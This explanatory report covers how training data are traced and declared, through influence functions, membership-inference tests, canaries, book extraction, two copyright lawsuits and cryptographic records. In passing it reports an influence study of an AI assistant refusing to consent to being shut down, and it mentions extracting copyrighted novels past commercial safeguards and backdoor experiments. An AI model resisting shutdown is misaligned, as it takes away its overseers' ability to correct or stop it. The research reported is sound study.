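L(z) is the model's loss on the document, which is low when the model predicts the text well. The gradient ∇L(z) lists, for each weight, how fast that loss would rise if the weight increased slightly, and ∇f does the same for the answer's log-probability. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks any change that would damage the model's predictions on the rest of the data. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

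Suppose a model had only one weight, with ∇f = 2, H = 10 and ∇L(z) = −3. The influence would be

−2 × (1/10) × (−3) = 0.6

Dividing this result by the number of training documents gives an estimate of the effect of adding another copy of the document. With 1,000 documents, the log-probability would rise by about 0.0006, and removing the document would lower it by the same amount. If the other documents constrained the weight less, so that H was 1, both effects would be ten times larger.

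This takes a lot of computation for a real model because H has a row and a column for every weight. For a billion weights, it would have a billion billion entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of H mainly from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, each table has about a million entries, while the layer's full part of H would have a trillion.

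The formula also requires a gradient for every training document, and each gradient contains one number for every weight in the model. Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation by first selecting documents that shared words with the question, or by handling dozens of questions in one pass through the data. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the training data.

In one of their tests, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from its crew. A text search would miss this passage because it had few words in common with the reply.

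The amount of computation is a less basic problem than the formula's assumption that training reached a single best set of weights. A large network has many equally good sets, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. In practice, influence functions estimate a more local effect, which is how the finished model would change if it adjusted to the document while staying close to its current weights and predictions. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this local effect, not against retrained models.

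### Comparing estimates with retrained models

To test an estimate properly, researchers remove a random 1% of the training data, retrain the model and record its loss on a question. They repeat this with many random subsets, then correlate the order of the actual losses with the order the method predicted. A score of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) came close to a perfect score. It calculated the influence exactly, by working backwards through every step of training, instead of approximating H. It also fixed the random choices, so that only a change in the data could change the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on other models.

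| Study | Model | Data removed | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | 1% | 0.97 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Small image classifier | 1% | 0.96 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuning | 1% | 0.995 |
| Chen and colleagues | Small image classifier | 1% | 0.91 |
| Chen and colleagues | Small image classifier | 5% | 0.78 |

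The older methods that Ilyas and Engstrom tested scored about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. So researchers can predict how a model's output would change if its training data changed, at least in these conditions, and many of the earlier failures came from poor approximations.

The language-model results cover only fine-tuning, though, and pretraining is harder. In *STRIDE* (2026), which tested models of up to 1.38 billion weights pretrained from scratch, two older methods scored only about 0.07 to 0.15, and the paper's new method did better. Checking estimates by retraining also takes a lot of computing, about 5,700 GPU hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

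No entry in an inventory resembles a random 1% of the data, either. A reader would want to know what would happen without a whole source, such as every repair forum, whose documents resemble one another. The near-perfect scores don't measure how well the method would predict that.

### Facts and the documents that state them

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested whether the documents that state a fact are the ones that most influence a model to give it (*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2024). They trained a model with 8 billion weights on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and took 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages from all of C4 with each of three methods: BM25, Gecko (a program that searches by meaning), and TrackStar (their own version of influence functions).

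They then used another model to judge whether any of the ten passages stated the fact. To measure influence, they gave the finished model one extra training step on each passage separately, recorded the change in the probability of the right answer, and averaged the ten changes.

| Method | Facts for which a retrieved passage stated the fact | Average rise in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
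| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

The search methods were much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

Many of the influential passages seem to have helped the model make a good guess. When the model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, so the model may have been guessing from the name. Other results look like noise. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit advertised a comedy podcast.

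The extra training step probably exaggerates the gap, because a passage from which the model learned a fact early in training can have little effect when the model trains on it again. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with the usual loss, a word's gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident of that word. If the model already gives the right word a probability of 99%, the gradient is scaled by a factor of only 0.01. A passage from which the model first learned where Cadillac was founded could therefore score low on both TrackStar's ranking and the test of influence. Chang and colleagues also found that more of the influential passages stated the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in today's much larger models.

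So if the washing-machine shop found the error code in a listed source, that would not prove the source produced the answer. The model might have answered "a blocked drain pump" because that was the usual fault in thousands of threads about other machines. The inventory could correctly list both the right manual and those threads, and the shop should check the answer against the manual even though the threads might be why the model gave it.

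### Reasoning and documents that show procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared how two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, answer factual questions and simple maths questions. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 questions of each type. The maths questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or simple equations.

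For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the maths questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues did find steps of the solution elsewhere in the data, in documents outside the top 500.

The influential documents for maths questions mostly showed how to carry out a procedure. For slope questions, they included JavaScript code and textbook exercises that calculate a slope from two points. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Different factual questions mostly depended on different documents.

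Individual documents also influenced maths answers less than factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned general procedures from many examples and were not retrieving stored answers. They acknowledge that the models may instead have relied on rare documents outside the sample of 5 million. They think this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the similar rankings across slope questions support their view. But they didn't retrain the models without the influential pretraining documents, and they left out the influence of the fine-tuning data.

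If they are right, a longer list of documents would do little to explain a model's reasoning. The model did not learn to calculate slopes from any single page, and removing one tutorial would probably change nothing. For reasoning, the exact mix of broad kinds of data, which the EU's form leaves out, may matter more than the names of the sources. Pages from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents for maths about ten times as often as expected by chance, and other sources of code appeared about twice as often.

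### Putting a measured influence beside each source

An inventory could in principle add a column giving each source's influence, but the most accurate method of measuring it would take a lot of compute. Ilyas and Engstrom estimate that each question takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, so a hundred questions about appliances would take the compute of 300 to 500 training runs.

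TrackStar needs much less computation per question because it compresses each document's gradient to about 65,000 numbers and stores them for reuse. But the stored gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would need about 750 terabytes, even if each counted as a single passage. These requirements may fall. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proves that a developer could prepare in advance to predict what a model would output if any chosen part of its training data were left out. The proof depends on an assumption about the stability of training that Gunn has tested only on a very small model, and halving the error would roughly quadruple the storage.

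The developer could save money by measuring influence on an average. Chen and colleagues point out that one backward pass through training can give every document's influence on any weighted sum of answers, so the average over 500 questions takes no more computation than a single question. But an average can hide opposing effects. If repair forums made the chatbot better on error codes and worse on guarantee terms, the two effects could cancel out and the column would show zero. Estimating the effects separately with fewer passes than questions is much less accurate. When Chen and colleagues used 50 passes for 500 questions, the correlation with retraining fell from 0.995 to 0.39 for the language model.

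The figures would also vary between training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes measuring how data affect the whole range of models that training might produce. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this variation by fixing the random choices in training, which suits a question about one particular model. The inventory would have to specify which kind of figure it gave.

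A list of inputs based on tracing outputs to training data would have to name the attribution method used. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on three kinds of task and found that none was best at all of them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supported their claim. A developer facing a copyright lawsuit, for example, would have reason to prefer a method that gave the plaintiff's books a low score.

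Redundancy makes the figures harder both to estimate and to interpret. Yu and colleagues trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When each fact came from one document, a method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. When each fact came from 50 documents, fewer than 10% of them appeared in TRAK's top 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Much of the decline happened because the methods averaged over every word in a document. After Yu and colleagues corrected for the model's confidence and counted only the ten highest-scoring words, several methods found nearly all the right documents in one of the two tasks.

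A developer who finds all 50 documents still doesn't know how much the model relied on their source. Adding up the documents' individual influences can give zero when the documents are redundant, like the three in the earlier example, even though removing them all would change the answer.

A more useful test would be to remove a few whole sources and retrain, as O'Brien and colleagues did with documents on biology. An entry could then read: "Without repair forums, correct answers to 500 appliance questions fell from 62% to 49%, averaged over three runs of a small version of the model." These numbers are invented, but a reader could tell what the developer had removed, which questions the result applied to and how far to trust it. The drop would still understate what the model had learned from the forums if scanned manuals elsewhere in the data covered the same error codes.

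## Testing closed models for undeclared training data

Only someone with the training data can remove a source and retrain. The owner of a repair forum who suspects that a commercial model was trained on its threads usually has access only to the finished model, often through an online service. Researchers have developed tests for this situation, as they have for undeclared upstream models. Most of these tests start with a text the tester already has and look for signs that the model was trained on it.

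### Membership inference with Min-K% Prob

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It works because training makes a model better at predicting the texts it trains on. The simplest version measures the probability the model assigns to the whole text. But this also flags text that any model would predict well, such as a standard guarantee clause.

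Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a test called Min-K% Prob, which uses only the least predictable words. A text that is new to a model usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, such as an odd name or number. If the model has trained on the text, those words should be less improbable. The test has four steps:

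1. Run the text through the model and record the probability of each token, given the tokens before it.
2. Keep the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Shi and colleagues kept 20%.
3. Take the logarithm of each of these probabilities and average them.
4. If the average is above a chosen threshold, flag the text as training data.

For example, in a forum post of ten tokens, the test keeps two. If their probabilities are 0.05 and 0.01, the average of their natural logarithms is

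(−3.0 − 4.6) / 2 = −3.8

If the two lowest probabilities in another post are 0.01 and 0.0001, the average of their logarithms is −6.9. With a threshold of −5, the test would flag only the first post.

Shi and colleagues evaluated the test on a dataset they built, called WikiMIA. It has 394 older Wikipedia pages about events, which the models had probably trained on, and 394 pages created since the start of 2023, which were too new for the models to have seen. Researchers usually score such tests by AUC, the probability that a random training text gets a higher score than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best earlier method. Shi and colleagues then tested GPT-3 on passages from 100 books in Books3, a collection that includes copyrighted books. For nearly 90% of the books, the test flagged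 more than half of the passages as training data.

### Why the early results were misleading

The two halves of WikiMIA also differ in age. A page about an event in 2023 contains new names and subjects, so an older model would assign it a low probability whether or not the test could detect training data.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by using the Pythia models, whose training data, the Pile, is public and comes with similar texts that the models did not train on. Five tests, including Min-K% Prob, had AUCs below 0.6 on nearly every kind of text. On Wikipedia pages, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.52 for the largest model. When Duan and colleagues replaced the unseen pages with articles from August 2023 or later, the AUC rose to 0.72, even with the same model and training texts.

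In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) kept WikiMIA's recent pages but replaced the older ones with Wikipedia text that Pythia had never trained on. Min-K% Prob still had an AUC of about 0.7, so it was separating old pages from new ones.

A test can do well on these datasets without consulting the model being tested. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, wrote a program that guessed a WikiMIA page was training data if it mentioned no date after 2022. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the program identified 52% of the training pages, compared with 43% for the best published test. A simple classifier based on which words appeared in each page identified 95%.

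Das and colleagues beat the published tests on all eight datasets they examined. On the set of old and new books that Shi and colleagues had used to choose their threshold for GPT-3, a word-based classifier had an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.88 for Min-K% Prob. GPT-3 may well have trained on the Books3 books, but the Min-K% Prob result is weak evidence of this because the test may have been detecting older books. Published tests for CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions, have had the same problem. Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, found that their AUC fell to about 0.51 once the training and unseen examples came from the same source.

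Unseen text is also hard to define. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's unseen Wikipedia texts also appeared in its training data. Conversely, when they replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the tests almost never flagged the edited text as training data. A test might therefore miss a forum thread if the developer had trained only on another website's slightly altered copy.

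### Comparing with models that never saw the text

Stronger tests compare the suspect model with reference models whose training data the tester knows. This helps correct for text that any model would predict well. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained each one on a random half of a dataset, so for any text in it they could compare the suspect model with some models that had trained on that text and others that had not.

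Even with 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size when the models trained on each text once, as is common in pretraining. For the largest model, it was 0.55. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be one model's training data, 287 were not in that data. Detection became easier when a model trained on its data ten times, with the AUC rising from 0.57 after the first pass to 0.80 after the last.

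In a newer experiment, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from Ai2. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. Their reference model was Ai2's own, which had trained on the same data in the same order except for the replaced passages. No outsider could have such a reference model for a closed model.

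For documents inserted once, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.53. Comparison with the reference raised this to 0.77, but with false alarms limited to 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A version that allowed for random variation within each document detected 8.8%. Much of a document's effect had faded by the end of this stage of training. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of the stage kept at most about 21% of their peak effect. The remaining effect was small and varied too much between documents for reliable detection. Post-training removed only about 11% of the remaining average effect.

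The repair forum's owner might do better than these averages suggest. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, which are short and often formulaic. Repetition also helped, and the test caught 79% of scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues inserted eight times, though from only about 100 pairs. But most of the advantage disappeared when an earlier public version of OLMo replaced the near-perfect reference, and separate thresholds then caught just 2.8% of all documents inserted once.

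### When most flags are wrong

A low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the forum's owner tests 10,000 threads and the developer trained on 100 of them. The test catches 20% of the training texts and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

correct flags = 100 × 0.20 = 20

wrong flags = 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

share of flags that are correct = 20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 17%

About five in six flags are wrong because unused threads far outnumber used ones. The table shows how the share of correct flags depends on the proportion of tested texts that were in the training data. The last column uses the 3.8% detection rate from the OLMo experiment.

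| Tested texts that were in the training data | Correct flags, if the test catches 20% | Correct flags, if the test catches 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 17% | 4% |
| 5% | 51% | 17% |
| 50% | 95% | 79% |

The flags are reliable only if the owner already has good reason to think the developer used many of the threads. The owner also can't tell which row of the table applies, because they don't know what proportion of the threads is in the training data.

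### Testing a whole collection

The owner may only need to know whether the developer trained on the forum at all, not which threads it used. In that case, combining many weak signals can produce strong evidence. This approach is called dataset inference.

In the version by Maini and colleagues, the owner supplies a set of published texts that the developer may have used and a set of similar texts that the developer could not have had, such as unpublished drafts. The tester splits each set in half, runs many membership tests on the first halves, and fits a simple statistical model to find which tests best separate the published texts from the unpublished ones. The tester then scores the second halves with this model and checks whether the two sets' scores differ by more than chance would explain.

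Maini and colleagues tried this test on Pythia with different parts of the Pile, using about 1,000 passages for each set. The test detected every part that Pythia had trained on, with p-values below 0.1. When neither set had been in the training data, the p-values were above 0.5. But with a threshold of 0.1, chance alone would produce a false positive up to one time in ten, which is too often for an accusation in court.

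Banaei and colleagues estimated that with their near-perfect reference, 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With the earlier public version of OLMo, they would have needed 87 pairs. The matching matters more than the number of texts. When they compared unseen Stack Exchange posts with 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers would not remove this error, because the model had trained on many other papers, which made all papers of that kind easier for it to predict.

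The forum's owner would therefore need unpublished threads that closely resemble the published ones, and few forums have many of those. Private messages between members might be written too differently. Most versions also need the model's token probabilities. Maini and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, could get these from the company. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes a method that needs only the model's answers, but it may not work if the developer used fewer than half of the texts.

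### Why these tests may not count as proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that none of this should convince a judge. For a test result to count as proof, the accuser must know how often the same result would occur if the developer had not trained on the text. Measuring that requires retraining the model without the text, and an outsider has neither the training data nor the money. Testing other texts on the same model doesn't solve the problem, because the model might treat this text unusually.

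Comparing a published text with unpublished alternatives can also fail, because publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia with every excerpt from the novels removed. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to the same text about Leo Osborne, because it has learned about Harry Potter from the rest of Wikipedia. A tester would wrongly conclude that the developer had trained on the novels. Similarly, some authors who sued OpenAI cited ChatGPT's ability to summarise their books as evidence that it was trained on them, but it could have learned to do so from Wikipedia or reviews.

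This objection is strongest for famous works. Few people review or quote an old thread about a blocked drain pump, so publishing it probably has little effect on the rest of the web. The objection is also about proof, so a suspicious test result can still be a good reason to question the developer. But the objection means that a membership test alone shouldn't settle a dispute about whether a developer left a source off its list.

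Zhang and colleagues accept three other kinds of evidence. The first uses planted marker texts, also called canaries, and requires the owner to act before the developer collects the data. The owner generates a large number of random codes, picks one at random, and hides it in the forum's pages where crawlers will find it but people won't. Later, the owner measures how probable the model considers each code. If the planted code ranks among the top k of N codes, the chance of this happening without training on it is at most

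k / N

With 1,000 codes, the planted one would rank in the top ten by luck at most 1% of the time. This holds however the developer trained the model, because the owner chose the code at random and nobody else had a reason to write about it. The owner doesn't need to retrain anything or find matching texts. However, the method doesn't work for pages that a developer has already collected, and a developer's cleaning software might remove the hidden code. A code that appears only once in the training data may also leave too weak a trace to detect.

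The second kind of evidence is a watermark that the owner adds to the text before publishing it, like the watermarks used to detect distillation. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which training on watermarked text was detectable when only 5% of the training text had the watermark. One repair forum would make up far less than 5% of a pretraining dataset, so watermarks may work better for fine-tuning data. The third kind is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage.

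### Recovering text from a model

If a model reproduces several pages of a novel from a short prompt, it is very unlikely to have done so by chance. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 downloadable models for memorised text from 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books completely, including the first Harry Potter novel, nearly all of which it could reproduce from the opening words.

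Commercial services have safeguards against this, but they don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models released in 2025. They recovered about 96% of the same novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, so its low figure doesn't show that OpenAI used less of the book.

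Failure to extract a text from a model is generally weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the training texts that their membership test had correctly identified with the most confidence. They estimated that even the easiest of these texts would take about 230,000 attempts to recover with 90% confidence.

Extracting a short passage can also mislead, because the model may not have trained on an exact copy of it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it could produce exactly when given the first. They then removed every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

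Some of the passages had near-copies in the data that differed by only a few characters, and others had shorter fragments spread across several documents. Some were predictable, such as sequences of numbers. When Liu and colleagues also removed partial matches, the new model could complete only about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on a different model, found that many of the passages its model could complete were software licences and other standard text.

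Liu and colleagues also built fine-tuning datasets that contained no long stretch of a chosen passage but still taught a model to complete it. A developer could therefore truthfully say that, by a common technical definition, a passage was not in its training data, even though the model could reproduce it.

The evidence from whole novels still holds despite these results, since no one could predict hundreds of pages from a pattern. But the results limit what that evidence proves about an inventory. If a model recites a novel, its developer must have trained it on the novel's text in some form, but an outsider can't tell whether the text came from a pirated collection, a licensed e-book or passages that fans had posted online. The developer's inventory might be missing only some of those sources.

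### Why outsiders can't show that a list is complete

All these tests require a text to check. The forum's owner can test the forum's threads, and a novelist can test a novel, but nobody can test a source they haven't thought of. Shen and colleagues consider it very difficult, without knowing what to test for, to verify that a developer has disclosed all its data.

Even when a tester has the right text, a negative result proves little. If a test catches only 3.8% of training texts, an auditor could run it on a million documents without finding anything undeclared, and the developer's list could still omit most of the model's sources.

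A positive result reveals an omission only if the list is specific enough to rule the text out, so a vague declaration is safer for the developer than a detailed one. If a developer says it didn't train on books from Books3, detecting a code planted in a Books3 file could prove the claim false. Anthropic's description of its "proprietary mix" would be much harder to contradict, because almost any text would fit one of its broad categories.

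Testing a model can't uncover every omission. Shen and colleagues note that querying a model can't reveal whether the people in its data consented, or whether a company paid its data workers what it reported. That information exists only in records and people's memories.

### What two lawsuits revealed about books

American courts can obtain those records through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Two groups of authors suing AI companies learned through discovery about book collections that the companies had not named in their public documents.

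Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* describes how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books from Books3 and two online libraries, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books. Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

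The records also show that Anthropic put the books in a central library, chose different subsets for training, and kept some copies after deciding not to train on them. A lawyer who saw only the download records would therefore have overestimated what the models had trained on.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the undeclared sources were similar. Meta had named Books3 in its 2023 paper on the first Llama model, but for Llama 2 it said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. Discovery revealed that Meta had also downloaded books from Library Genesis and, later, from Anna's Archive, another pirate library. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in Meta's favour on fair use, mainly because the plaintiffs offered too little evidence that the training harmed the market for their books.

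The case also provides a rare comparison between a test on a model and its developer's records. Meta's records showed that it had used the authors' books, but when its expert tried to make Llama models reproduce them, the models never produced more than 50 tokens from any book. Someone who relied on that test might have concluded that Meta hadn't used the books.

Discovery can reveal a dataset that no outsider had thought to test for, because it starts from the developer's files. A regulator with access to those files could do the same without a lawsuit. But discovery is slow and expensive, courts often keep the documents secret, and lawyers can demand only what is relevant to their case. These authors' lawyers asked about books, so a forum owner could not learn from either ruling whether the company had trained on repair threads.

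## Whether declarations can be verified, enforced and put to use

In the two book cases, lawyers had to work out what the companies had done from files kept for other purposes. A developer could instead make a record during training that others can check later. How much such a record proves depends on who makes it and what it covers.

### Signing a record during training

The simplest record is a signed list of hashes. Before training, the developer hashes every document in the dataset and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the list and that nobody has changed it since. After training, the developer adds a hash of the finished weights.

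The developer doesn't have to publish the whole list. It can combine the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until only one hash, the root, is left. For four documents, a to d, with H for the hash calculation:

root = H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) )

This is called a Merkle tree. Changing any document would change the root, so publishing the root commits the developer to the entire dataset. To prove that document a was in it, the developer reveals the hash of b and the combined hash of c and d, and a checker recalculates the root. Doubling the number of documents adds one hash to the proof, so 29 hashes would be enough for the 332 million documents behind *OPEN-1B*. The repair forum's owner could get proof that a thread was on the list without seeing anyone else's documents.

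But the text would have to match exactly. If the developer had removed a menu or corrected a typo, the owner's copy of the thread would have a different hash from the developer's. Shen and colleagues consider this need for an exact match a key drawback of cryptographic methods.

A signature also doesn't make a list accurate. A developer could hash a licensed book collection it never used and leave out a pirated one it did use. The signature would prove only that the list is unaltered, which at least prevents the developer from revising it after someone complains.

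Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, built a system that produces such a record automatically. Small programs list the installed software before a job starts, track what it loads while it runs, look up known vulnerabilities, and tie the results to the AIBOM with a Merkle tree. They report that 98.7% of the record and results could be reproduced, and that the system reduced manual oversight by 63%. But they tested it in a simulated environment, on a model that uses decision trees to predict cancer outcomes and is far smaller and simpler than a foundation model. Their format includes hashes of the model and its outputs, but describes the training data only through references to the source datasets, so the reader still has to trust whoever wrote that entry.

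Secure hardware can reduce the need for trust. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot alter. The chip hashes the program and the data it loads, then signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the training runs in this area, the attestation can show that this code, given these files, produced these weights.

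Two research prototypes use this approach. Atlas covers the steps from data preparation to deployment, and Laminator uses attestations to support statements in model cards and datasheets. Laminator can also link an individual answer to the model and prompt that produced it, which would let the washing-machine shop check that its supplier hadn't swapped the rented model without telling it. A third prototype, AIBoMGen, relies on a neutral company instead of a chip. The developer trains the model on that company's platform, which monitors the job and signs the AIBOM. All three prototypes were tested on models much smaller than the one the shop rents.

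### Checking a record by repeating the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a different kind of proof in 2023. The developer gives a checker the training data, the code and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The checker retrains a few short stretches and compares the results with the saved weights. It also tests whether each saved copy is unusually good at predicting the text it had supposedly just trained on, since models briefly remember recent examples better. In experiments with GPT-2, an early and small language model, these checks exposed many kinds of forged record. But ordinary retraining never reproduces the weights exactly, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and a few hundred undeclared documents could go unnoticed.

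Exact replay, as with *OPEN-1B*, removes that tolerance, so a single undeclared document would cause a mismatch. The weights that its developers published divide the run into about 810 stretches. Suppose a developer had slipped undeclared documents into 10 of them, and volunteers replayed a random tenth of the run. Their chance of catching at least one would be about

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

If the undeclared documents were all in one stretch, the chance of catching them would be only 10%. A large pirated library spread throughout training would be caught almost at once, but a small group of documents, like the 250 in the backdoor experiments, could be missed unless someone replayed the whole run.

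| Record | Unaltered? | Correct? | Complete? | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Decision-tree model |
| Attestation by a chip or neutral platform | Yes | Yes, if the training code uses what it loads | For that run, if the code can read nothing else | Small research models |
| Retraining with some tolerance | Yes | Mostly | Not for small additions | GPT-2 |
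| Exact replay of the whole run | Yes | Yes | For that run | 1.6 billion weights, at about five times the usual computing |

An attestation from a secure chip covers only the training run it records. If SmolLM3's developers had trained it on such a chip, the attestation would have included the hash of every FineMath file, but not the name of Llama, whose ratings had helped to select those files months earlier. Covering upstream models would require the makers of each dataset and model to sign their own records. A hash also cannot show whether the developer had a licence for a file, or whether the people mentioned in it had consented.

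### Five levels of disclosure

Even a perfectly verified record helps only if it contains what the reader needs. Shen and colleagues divide disclosure into five levels:

| Level | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Sources, size and processing; whether the data include personal, copyrighted or synthetic material |
| 1b. Supply chain | How and from whom the data came; licences, contracts, vendors, and the workers who labelled them |
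| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a particular document is in the data |
| 2b. Subset access | Samples of the data, or the prompts used to generate some of them |
| 2c. Full access | The whole dataset for at least one stage of development |

The EU's summary and California's law both require only level 1 disclosure, apart from naming some public datasets that anyone can download. Protecting an individual's copyright or personal data requires at least level 2a, which no current policy mandates. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a law's aims and its requirements the specification gap. Legislators could close it by requiring more disclosure, or researchers could find ways to meet the same aims with less. A Merkle tree, for example, provides membership access without full access, at least for exact copies.

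They also describe an enforcement gap between what the law requires and what authorities make companies do, and an impact gap between disclosure and any change in how companies behave or what the public understands.

### What food labels suggest about enforcement

Advocates of AI documentation often compare it to the nutrition label on food. Shen and colleagues reply that American food labeling rules are poorly enforced. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims. Federal law lets competitors sue, but not consumers. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over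 a drink marketed as containing pomegranate, while POM was under investigation for its own health claims.

These figures are old, and injunctions are only one way to enforce a rule. Still, the figures show that regulated labels can often be wrong. The comparison applies only partly to AI, because the two problems are difficult in different ways.

A laboratory can easily check a food label by buying a carton of juice and measuring the vitamin C, which is how the FDA arrived at its 48%. Nobody can measure a model's training data this way, and the tests described in the previous section miss most of what a developer used. But there are far fewer training data summaries than food labels. The AI Accountability Lab has collected 80 EU summaries, so a regulator with access to developers' files could examine every one.

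Labelling rules can also encourage companies to declare too much. After the US required companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. A training-data law that punished only omissions would encourage the same behaviour. Developers could name thousands of sources they had barely used, which would make their lists more complete but less accurate. They could also use a catch-all phrase, such as "publicly available online content", which would be too vague to show what they had used.

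### The EU's first requests for information

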